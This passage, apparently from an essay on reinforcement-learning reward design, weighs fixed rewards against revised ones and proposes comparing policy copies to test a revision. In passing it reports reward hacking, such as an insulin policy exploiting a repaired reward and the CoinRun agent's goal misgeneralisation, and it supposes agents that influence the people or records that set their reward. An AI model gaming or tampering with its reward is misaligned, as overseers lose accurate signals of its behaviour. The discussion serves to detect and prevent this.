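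His argument is about hypothetical systems, but ordinary training has small versions of both problems. The insulin policy got worse when it trained for too long on a repaired reward. Stopping the CoinRun agent's training would have preserved its habit of running past the coin. Both problems remain when people revise the reward, because each revision may introduce new errors that the policy can exploit. Revision still helps if people find and correct the errors faster than the policy learns to exploit them.

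A fixed reward is better when the task reward is right and the agent succeeds often enough to learn from it. If the agent needs help and the designer knows the route to the goal, a fixed potential is simpler than a changing one and has a stronger guarantee. A fixed reward also makes sense when the algorithm relies heavily on stored experience, or when the agent could influence the people or records that determine its reward.

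If the task reward is sound but the advice is doubtful, fading the advice out of the agent's choices takes little computation. An outer loop takes more, but is worthwhile when the advice might be good in some places and harmful in others. Neither method protects against a faulty task reward. Somebody has to judge what the current policy does to guard against that, and reward repair is a good option if the proxy is mostly right and its errors are concentrated in a few situations.

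Revising the reward is hardest to avoid in open-ended work such as writing, where any list of criteria can stop being adequate as the policy changes. Even there, scores that vary less than before, or a gap between the reward and an independent score, are better reasons to revise than a fixed schedule.

Bahrpeyma recommends that researchers also report runs with the reward updates frozen. An engineer can do the same during training by copying the policy, training one copy on the old reward and the other on the revised one, and comparing them on a score that wasn't used to revise the reward. The copies start with the same skills and get the same amount of further training, so a difference larger than the usual variation between runs must come from the reward.
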